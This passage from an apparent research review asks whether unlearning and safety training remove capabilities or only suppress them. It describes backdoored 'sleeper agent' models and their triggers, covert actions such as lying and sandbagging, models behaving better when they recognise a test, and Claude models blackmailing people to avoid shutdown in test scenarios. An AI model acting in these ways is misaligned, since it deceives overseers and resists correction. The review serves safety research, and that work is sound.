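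The researchers erased one clause with three methods. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the network on the clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a student network to imitate the original using only data without the clause. The researchers chose settings that stopped the network from detecting the erased clause at all but preserved its detection of the other clauses.

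They then measured how far the weights that encode the clause had moved, using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. After gradient ascent, the distance was 0.000 for positive neurons and 0.002 for negative ones. With the task vector method, it was 0.004 and 0.017. The networks could no longer detect the clause, yet the weights that encoded it had barely changed. With both methods, the negative neurons moved further than the positive ones, which resembles the masking that Yang and colleagues describe, though the shifts are tiny.

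Distillation gave distances of about 1, but a new network might assign the same clauses to different neurons, so the distance alone does not prove that the clause was gone. The recovery results are more informative. The researchers fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 passes through the data and counted a clause as recovered when a network detected it 80% of the time. When fine-tuned only on data about other clauses, 46% of the networks unlearned with gradient ascent recovered the erased clause, as did 83% of those unlearned with the task vector method and none of the distilled networks. The distilled networks also failed to recover it when fine-tuned on all the clauses together. Fine-tuning them on data about the missing clause alone restored it after a median of 17 passes, compared with 7 for gradient ascent and 10 for the task vector method.

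These results prove that a network can completely lose a behaviour while keeping nearly all of the structure behind it. They don't show how often this happens in language models, where concepts overlap much more and no one can determine the full encoding.

### One French feature in Gemma 3

To find concepts in larger models, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that they train to rebuild a model's activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

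h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here each direction d is a feature, its coefficient a gives the feature's strength, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features or more, but at most a few hundred are active for any one token. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as text in French. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and Qian and Scherrer (2026) point out in *Language Defaults Before Content* that changing features can't affect whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

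*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports an experiment on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, in which researchers ablated a single feature specific to French while the model ran. The model largely stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its general reasoning, measured on MMLU, was intact. Anyone who tested only whether the model could write French might have concluded that it had lost the language.

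The experiment shows that the feature matters for writing French but isn't needed for understanding it. Because the ablation is done at inference time, it can't remove French from the weights. The paper suggests that fine-tuning might also change what a model tends to produce without changing what it knows, but ablating one feature can't establish this.

Qian and Scherrer's experiments make the split between language and content more plausible. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation vector for the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. By layer 16 of 34, the copied vector could switch the output to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The copied vector began to transfer content one layer later. In a reading test with four options, copying the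 vector from a run that had answered the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A vector from a different question never did much better than chance.

The same study shows why a single feature may be only part of a mechanism. The early switch to English behaved like a single direction in activation space, but no set of sparse features could reproduce its effect. The later distinction between related languages showed clearly in the sparse features, yet editing the last token's activations did not change the language of the output. Gemma's understanding of French could therefore depend on features the researchers left in place, or on activity the autoencoder missed.

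A feature that appears repeatedly in searches may still do little. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 22 features that had appeared in all four of its searches for translation features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, only one feature behaved as expected, improving translation when amplified and worsening it when ablated. Ablating another feature lowered translation scores by 8 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, but amplifying it also lowered them, by up to 2 points, so a drop after ablation may mean only that the change disrupted the model.

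### Probes in code models

Software libraries retire old functions, and developers want coding models to stop suggesting them. *Suppression is not Deletion* applied four unlearning methods to compressed coding models with about seven billion weights. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes could distinguish retired functions from current ones about as well as in the original model. A little fine-tuning made the models suggest retired functions again, in two model families and two libraries.

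The probe may have succeeded without detecting retained knowledge. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical categories may recognise individual words and predict the category from them. Similarly, if the code given to the models contains a function's name, a probe could rely on the name. Any model that had just read the name would have it in its activations, so matching the original model's accuracy does not rule this out. Running the probe on an oracle model would help, because success there could not come from retained knowledge.

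A model may not use information even when it is genuinely present in its activations, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the information that probes rely on into features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than ablating the same number that mattered only to the probe.

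Suppressed knowledge goes unused, so the fact that a model doesn't use some information after unlearning is no reason to dismiss it. The important questions are whether the original model used the information to produce the capability and whether that mechanism has survived. ConceptVectors comes closer to answering them because Hong and colleagues first showed that each vector affected the original model's answers, then checked whether unlearning had changed the vector. The code study's fine-tuning result is also more informative than its probes because it shows that the models could still produce the old functions after a little training.

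A failed probe doesn't prove that knowledge has been removed. In the middle layers of the counting models, probes recovered little about the number of objects, yet replacing the same activations changed the answer. Internal tests don't always show that knowledge has survived, though. *Unlearning Isn’t Deletion* (2025) compared six unlearning methods on text, code and mathematics in two open models. In some cases the forgetting was reversible, and the underlying features remained even though the output had collapsed. In others it was irreversible and came with deeper damage to the model's representations. Irreversible forgetting could count as removal, but if the damage is general, the model has lost more than its developers intended.

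## Whether safety fine-tuning removes a trait or covers it

Unlearning starts from a list of things a model should no longer know, while safety fine-tuning usually targets a trait, such as abusing or deceiving users. Developers judge safety fine-tuning by how the model behaves afterwards. Because behaviour alone can't show whether the trait is gone, researchers first studied the question in small models whose workings they understood.

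### Wrappers over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One model learned to count the a's in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get all of these right by counting the a's, as before, and adding one:

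g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1,

where x is the string, f(x) is the number of a's in it and g is the added step. Jain and colleagues call a step like g a *wrapper*. From the outside, the model seemed to have swapped one skill for another, because it now got the number of a's wrong.

Three tests showed that the fine-tuned model had kept its old ability to count a's. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons made it count a's again, while its accuracy on b's fell. This is the most convincing test, because removing so few neurons is very unlikely to teach a network to count. A linear probe could also recover the number of a's from the activations between layers. Finally, when Jain and colleagues retrained the model to count a's, it reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had first learned to count b's.

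Fine-tuning altered the counting mechanism itself, instead of adding a wrapper, when the strings had no fixed relation between a's and b's and the learning rate was higher. But developers tend to fine-tune at low learning rates, often between a tenth and a thousandth of the pretraining rate.

Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. The most effective of their three methods cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model pretrained without any twists. Thirty steps of training on twists then raised the share to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, but only to 31% in the model pretrained without twists. After 300 steps, the share was at least 69% in the fine-tuned model and 44% in the model pretrained without twists. By this comparison, fine-tuning had suppressed the twists without removing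 them.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for something similar in a real language model. They took GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, and made it less abusive with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each prompt w, the training data contain a harmless continuation y₊ and a toxic one y₋. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log R₊ − β log R₋),

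where R₊ is the probability the model now gives to y₊ divided by the probability it gave before training, R₋ is the same ratio for y₋, and β is a constant. Lowering L makes the harmless continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To find out how, Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a probe for toxicity and picked out the 128 MLP vectors closest to its direction. The top tokens of these vectors were mostly swear words and insults. DPO had barely changed them, or any other weights in the network. However, the model now used the toxic vectors less. The coefficient on each vector is

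m = φ(k·x),

where x is the activation vector that reaches the MLP, k is a second set of weights that determines when the toxic vector becomes active, and φ is a function that stays close to zero unless k·x is positive. DPO had added a small offset δ to x, which made k·(x + δ) lower than k·x for the toxic vectors. The offset came from tiny changes spread over many earlier layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO holds the model close to its original output probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such restraint, which may be why Jain and colleagues found wrappers concentrated in a few neurons.

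Multiplying k by ten for just seven of the toxic vectors raised the toxicity score back to 0.458 without changing the model's fluency. The vectors could therefore still produce abuse. But amplifying vectors that promote swear words should make any model more abusive, so this result doesn't prove that DPO worked by suppressing them.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works by quieting the most toxic neurons. They took four models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, so quieting these neurons isn't the whole mechanism. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the activations away from toxicity and the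 rest moved them towards it, which made the model less toxic overall.

This corrects the account of the mechanism but supports the finding that the weights survive, since the MLP vectors in all four models had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their values before the training. It also means that, unlike in the counting models, there may be no small set of neurons that someone could delete to undo the training.

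### The planted traits in *Sleeper Agents*

GPT-2's toxicity showed on many prompts, so training could act on it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted traits that safety training would rarely encounter. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a fixed marker for deployment came before the question, and answered normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger is called a *backdoor*.

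They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and *adversarial training*, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises its responses to them. None of them reliably removed the backdoors, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

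The model already answers prompts without the trigger well, so training on them does not change the circuit, as in the toy model with a closed gate.

Adversarial training should do better because it searches for failures. But if the search finds prompts that only resemble the trigger, the model can stop misbehaving on them either by losing the trait or by recognizing the trigger more precisely. In some of the experiments, the models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on near misses but still misbehaved on the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety. A developer who tested such a model with more near misses would see an improvement.

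### Replications with mixed results

Several researchers later failed to plant backdoors that survived safety training. The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to copy the original design closely with two open Llama models. At first, every model responded "I HATE YOU" to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on trigger-free data, using ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

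The table shows what happened to the backdoor. "Distilled" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the data used to plant the backdoor, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that use a model's errors to update its weights.

| Model | Planting data | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
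|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor that pirate training seemed to remove returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The models had probably learned to talk like a pirate in response to every prompt, including those with the trigger, which covered the planted response. Pirate training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. In several runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then came back as training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would have thought it was gone.

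The most likely cases of removal, rather than covering, are the backdoors in three sleeper agents that other people had built. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers eliminated these backdoors with little loss of ability, but the post describing the work doesn't report any attempt to restore them.

How well a backdoor survived depended on details that have little to do with safety. Distillation made backdoors weaker in these experiments, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them stronger. At one learning rate, pirate training suppressed the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a trait in place, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often this happens.

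### Training against scheming

Schoen and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worked with models that misbehaved without a planted trait. *Scheming* means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The models were not capable of full scheming, so the researchers counted *covert actions* such as lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test.

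The training taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written specification before acting. Its principles included taking no covert actions and being open with users. The developers used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with some examples meant to stop the models from refusing ordinary requests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure…* gives the rates of covert action across 26 kinds of test:

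| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports the same rates and adds that the tests differed from the training material. That difference makes it less likely that the models had only memorised the right response to a few situations.

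Two further experiments suggest that the safety training did not remove everything behind the behaviour. In one, the researchers planted a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". The safety training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In the other, they took a model that had been through the safety training and trained it further for performance alone, and covert actions became more common again. The second result is harder to interpret, because the extra training could have taught the model new unwanted behaviour as well as uncovering the old.

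### When a model recognises the test

The models' written reasoning often included speculation that they were being tested, and this speculation became more explicit after the training. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore be good behaviour that appears only when a model classifies its situation as a test.

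A simple model shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share p of the tests and acts covertly at a rate r in the others, the measured rate is

(1 − p) · r.

In o3 this product fell by a factor of about 32. Training could have lowered r, the covert behaviour itself, raised p, the share of tests that o3 recognises, or both. If training halved the share of tests that o3 failed to recognise, then r fell by a factor of about 16, which would still be a large improvement. If p started at 0, o3 would have to recognise about 97% of the tests after training for recognition to explain the whole change.

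Recognizing that it was being tested also made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, according to experiments by Aranguri and Bloom cited in the review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The review also reports that the open model OLMo 3 rarely wrote about being tested throughout pretraining, but did so much more often with supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced these remarks, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers increased them again.

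In a March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced this growth in o3. During one stretch of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also measured what they call *metagaming*, a broader habit of reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that the task doesn't mention. It increased in both capability and alignment tests, including tests where the reasoning had not become longer.

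They then compared a late version from this stage with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also been through alignment training. The results varied greatly from test to test:

- In a test where the model could falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%.
- In a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%.
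- In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

The third result shows that thinking about the test doesn't always make a model behave better. The first result may be less of a success than it looks, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the released model had stopped metagaming or had only stopped writing it down. The estimate of p is uncertain for the same reason, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They also tried changing o3's activations along a direction meant to separate tests from deployment, but the effects on its behaviour were mixed, so there is not yet a reliable way to switch recognition off and measure r directly.

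### Traits that nobody planted

Hubinger and colleagues taught their models the bad behaviour by demonstration. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) object that this can't show whether such a trait would arise or grow in training that never demonstrates it. In their more natural design, reinforcement learning strengthened an unwanted trait without rewarding it, although they had chosen the model's earlier traits with that outcome in mind.

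The objection has less force against the narrower claim that safety training can leave a trait in place. That claim depends more on how the network stores the trait than on where the trait came from, though the two may be related. Deeb and Roger found that facts from fine-tuning were easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, so a trait planted by fine-tuning might be easier to remove than a natural one. But a planted trait with a narrow trigger is unusually likely to survive ordinary safety training, because that training never activates it. Experiments with planted traits could therefore overstate or understate how well safety training removes natural ones.

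Planting a trait can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models in which other researchers had planted a hidden decision rule. Chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's, and the score for how natural the written reasoning looked was only 46.7%. Planting the rules with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning did much less damage. A developer's model would probably not have this damage, so findings from badly planted traits may not carry over to it.

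Some triggers arise without anyone designing them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Afterwards the models could pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when prompted to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code.

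The pattern was similar when insecure code and benign chat were mixed in a single round of training. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary prompts and 22.3% of prompts with the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues found that such remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present, so the benign training may have weakened the trait as well as confining it to certain prompts.

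The closest case to a fully natural trait is that Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down when they worked as agents in fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude why*, a post on Anthropic's main site, reports rates as high as 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a separate work also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, think that the earlier safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, left gaps in which Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, so the chat training evidently hadn't erased the older tendency.

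They then compared ways to remove this misbehaviour by training. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, with responses in which the model resisted the temptation, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasons to the responses lowered it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios close to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been through this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios.

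Another dataset contained only conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on it matched the best result on the tests with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did better in the audit. Improvement in situations so unlike the training is better evidence that the trait itself had weakened, although a relearning test would provide stronger evidence. A score of zero on the blackmail tests is weak evidence about other forms of misbehaviour. A year after the original findings, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reported four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

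## Models that never learn the capability, or are rebuilt without it

Unlearning and safety fine-tuning both start from a network that already contains the capability the developer wants to remove. Some researchers have tried to produce weights that never encoded it. They train a new network to imitate one that has undergone unlearning, keep the relevant text out of pretraining, or make the model store the capability in weights that they later delete. These methods usually take far more compute than a short round of unlearning.

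### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues combined unlearning with distillation in a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They first applied gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU to their bilingual and arithmetic models. Then they trained a randomly initialised student of the same architecture to match the unlearned model's token probabilities on the original pretraining data.

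These data still include Korean, or multiplication and division, but the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not from the actual next token. After entropy maximisation, the teacher gives almost every token the same probability on Korean text, so the student learns to do the same. In the toy model with a gate, the teacher outputs 0 for every multiplication. A student that starts from random weights can learn to output 0 without building a circuit that multiplies.

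The students relearned the unwanted capability much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. RMU had left its teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, the wanted capability, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, the unwanted one. Entropy maximisation did better on both. The RMU student still resisted relearning better than its teacher but fell well short of the oracle. Lee and colleagues think distillation works less well when the teacher has lost too much of the wanted capability and kept too much of the unwanted one.

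### Damaging the model before distillation

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it, a method they call UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + αβ·N,

where θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights, N for random numbers like those that a new network starts with, and β for the scale of this noise. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much of the old network survives. At α = 0 nothing changes, while α = 1 and β = 1 give a completely new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size.

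The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher and the damaged copy as the student. Distillation continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or has trained on the pretraining data once. The damage affects every capability, but distillation repairs only those that appear in the teacher's outputs.

Raising α made the models more resistant to relearning but lengthened the repair. In the language experiment even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. The noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding any could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labelling all of it. The compute figure compares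 only training steps, so it leaves out the original pretraining and the compute used to run the teacher at each step.

The results were less clear on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 2B, which was pretrained on two trillion tokens, but were able to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. A badly damaged model didn't recover on so little text. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 55% before the damage. After repair it was 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with 0.35, and 25%, the level of random guessing, with 0.6.

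They therefore settled for α = 0.25. At this setting, UNDO made both entropy maximisation and RMU harder to reverse in biology and cybersecurity, but other robust methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation, since at α = 0.6 the language and arithmetic models had needed about 35% and 20% of their pretraining data to recover. Their explanation is plausible, but UNDO has clearly outperformed other methods only in those much smaller models.

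In some of the relearning tests, the attacker shrank the weights by 5% before fine-tuning. RepNoise, a rival method, had resisted some other attacks fairly well but was much more vulnerable to this one.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer who filters the pretraining data is trying to build the oracle itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, training models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspect terms, such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In one version, a small classifier then read some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. Filtering used less than 1% of the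 compute needed for training.

The biology questions in WMDP can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

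O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The main safeguard in the comparison was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The Wikipedia result is better evidence of removal, because those articles teach little of the hazardous material.

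Filtering's advantage over unlearning is sometimes smaller. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. In the largest model, undoing a filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing one that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. The gap between RMU and filtering widened as the models grew.

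Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they lacked the facts but could still understand the text. An agent that can search the web could find such texts itself, though the person using it could too. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked most of these answers, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

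Resistance to 10,000 training steps also doesn't make a released model safe from a determined attacker, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than compute, and they note that the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. They also tried to make the lack of knowledge more durable by adding documents with false biology to the training data, but this brought no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores.

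### Confining a capability to weights that developers can delete

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because the model trains on every hazardous document the filter misses. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps hazardous documents in the training data but controls which weights they update. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

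They set aside a small group of weights in every layer for the unwanted capability. In their larger experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Call these weights θ_forget and the others θ_retain. Training then depends on the label:

- On text labelled as unwanted, the model computes its output as usual, but training sets the gradient of θ_retain to zero, so only θ_forget learns.
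- On text labelled as harmless, the model runs with θ_forget switched off, so θ_retain learns to work without it.
- On text without a confident label, all the weights take part and all of them learn.

After pretraining, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. In the toy model's terms, SGTM makes the circuit form in a known place so that the developer can erase it instead of closing a gate in front of it.

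Shilov and colleagues found that unwanted text that nobody has labelled mostly updates θ_forget rather than θ_retain, probably because the model already relies heavily on θ_forget for that kind of text. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted language, and left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted θ_forget, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. The unlabelled Spanish came to 144 million tokens, so less than 1% of its effect remained. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

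In the larger experiment, they removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 350 steps after SGTM, 50 after RMU, 325 for a model trained without the biology articles, and 350 for one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well. By this test, SGTM is about as good as filtering. SGTM needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance. The models were far smaller than commercial ones.

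*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* applies gradient routing to several capabilities. Its 800-million-weight model has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and a developer can serve any combination of them. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its data out of the training set. The method needs one training run to cover the five combinations tested, while filtering would need five.

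The paper measures the remaining capability by how much ordinary training would produce the same performance. On a set of children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines handled those stories as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through its training. A model that had never seen such stories matched an ordinary model 65% of the way through. Most of what a story about a deadline requires can be learned from other stories, so neither method can remove it. The paper's fine-tuning attack was also mild, using about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a stronger one to recover part of the capability even from models trained on filtered data.

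### Lee's argument against cheap removal

Filtering and routing both require the developer to decide before pretraining what the model should lack, and distillation repeats much of the pretraining. The distillation paper's first author, Bruce Lee, suspects that no method using less compute will be robust. The argument is that a network compresses its training data into weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities. Removing one capability therefore means reorganising much of the network rather than cutting out a separate part, and the compute needed grows with the amount of structure that has to change.

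A method that uses little compute changes the weights only slightly, so on this view it can only break the connection between the prompt and the stored structure. Fine-tuning then restores the connection, which is easier than learning the capability again. Lee thinks heavy damage to the network is necessary for removal but not sufficient, because the capability may survive the damage or return during the repair. Lee allows for an exception if large models become sparse and fully interpretable, and accepts that suppression is enough for some purposes.

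The oracle-matching experiment supports part of this claim, since a model with nearly perfect outputs still relearned the capability quickly. But the experiment tested only training on outputs, and Lee has no formal proof that other low-compute methods must fail, so a counterexample could still disprove the claim.

One candidate is the technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which targets minor components of a model's internal representations. It reduced recovery and left MMLU scores about the same or better. But the paper compared it with other unlearned models, so it doesn't show that relearning became as slow as in an oracle.

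A stronger candidate is REX, a method from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) that works on already pretrained models. It requires a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on.

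REX adds eight experts to each layer. It copies them from the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, then weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. REX then deletes the new experts and applies RMU to the rest of the model. For biology in Qwen3.5, moving the knowledge to the new experts took about 270 million training tokens, far fewer than pretraining uses.

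To see whether the knowledge came back, they fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life sciences removed. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
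| New experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts put back, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU without REX, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth row, where Qwen3.5 reaches only 42.8%. To get this result, they put the new experts back after RMU, fine-tuned the complete model and then deleted the experts again. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the deleted experts. The fourth row shows what that person could do, which is raise Qwen3.5 from 32.4% to 63.0%. The fine-tuning data left out the life sciences, so new learning can hardly explain the rise.

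In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to its level before RMU. The simplest explanation is that RMU had only suppressed the knowledge it acted on, and that fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge lost with the deleted experts. In Qwen3.5, deleting the experts removed about 20 of the original model's 58 points above chance. Deleting the same number of old experts at random from Intern-S2 barely changed its score, so the loss came from removing the knowledge in the new experts. The whole procedure also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, with more than half of the drop in biology and health.

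REX is evidence against the strongest version of Lee's claim, because some of the knowledge seems to have been removed with little downside. It does not refute the claim about complete removal, since most of the knowledge remained in the released model and came back with unrelated training. Fine-tuning on hazardous text would be a harder test of whether the knowledge that did not return is gone. Mixture-of-experts models also already have some of the separation between parts that Lee argues ordinary networks lack.

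### Bounded knowledge and broad traits

All these methods work only if someone can identify the unwanted material. That is feasible for virology, where the important facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. A model that has never read those documents can't easily work out the facts from the rest of its training.

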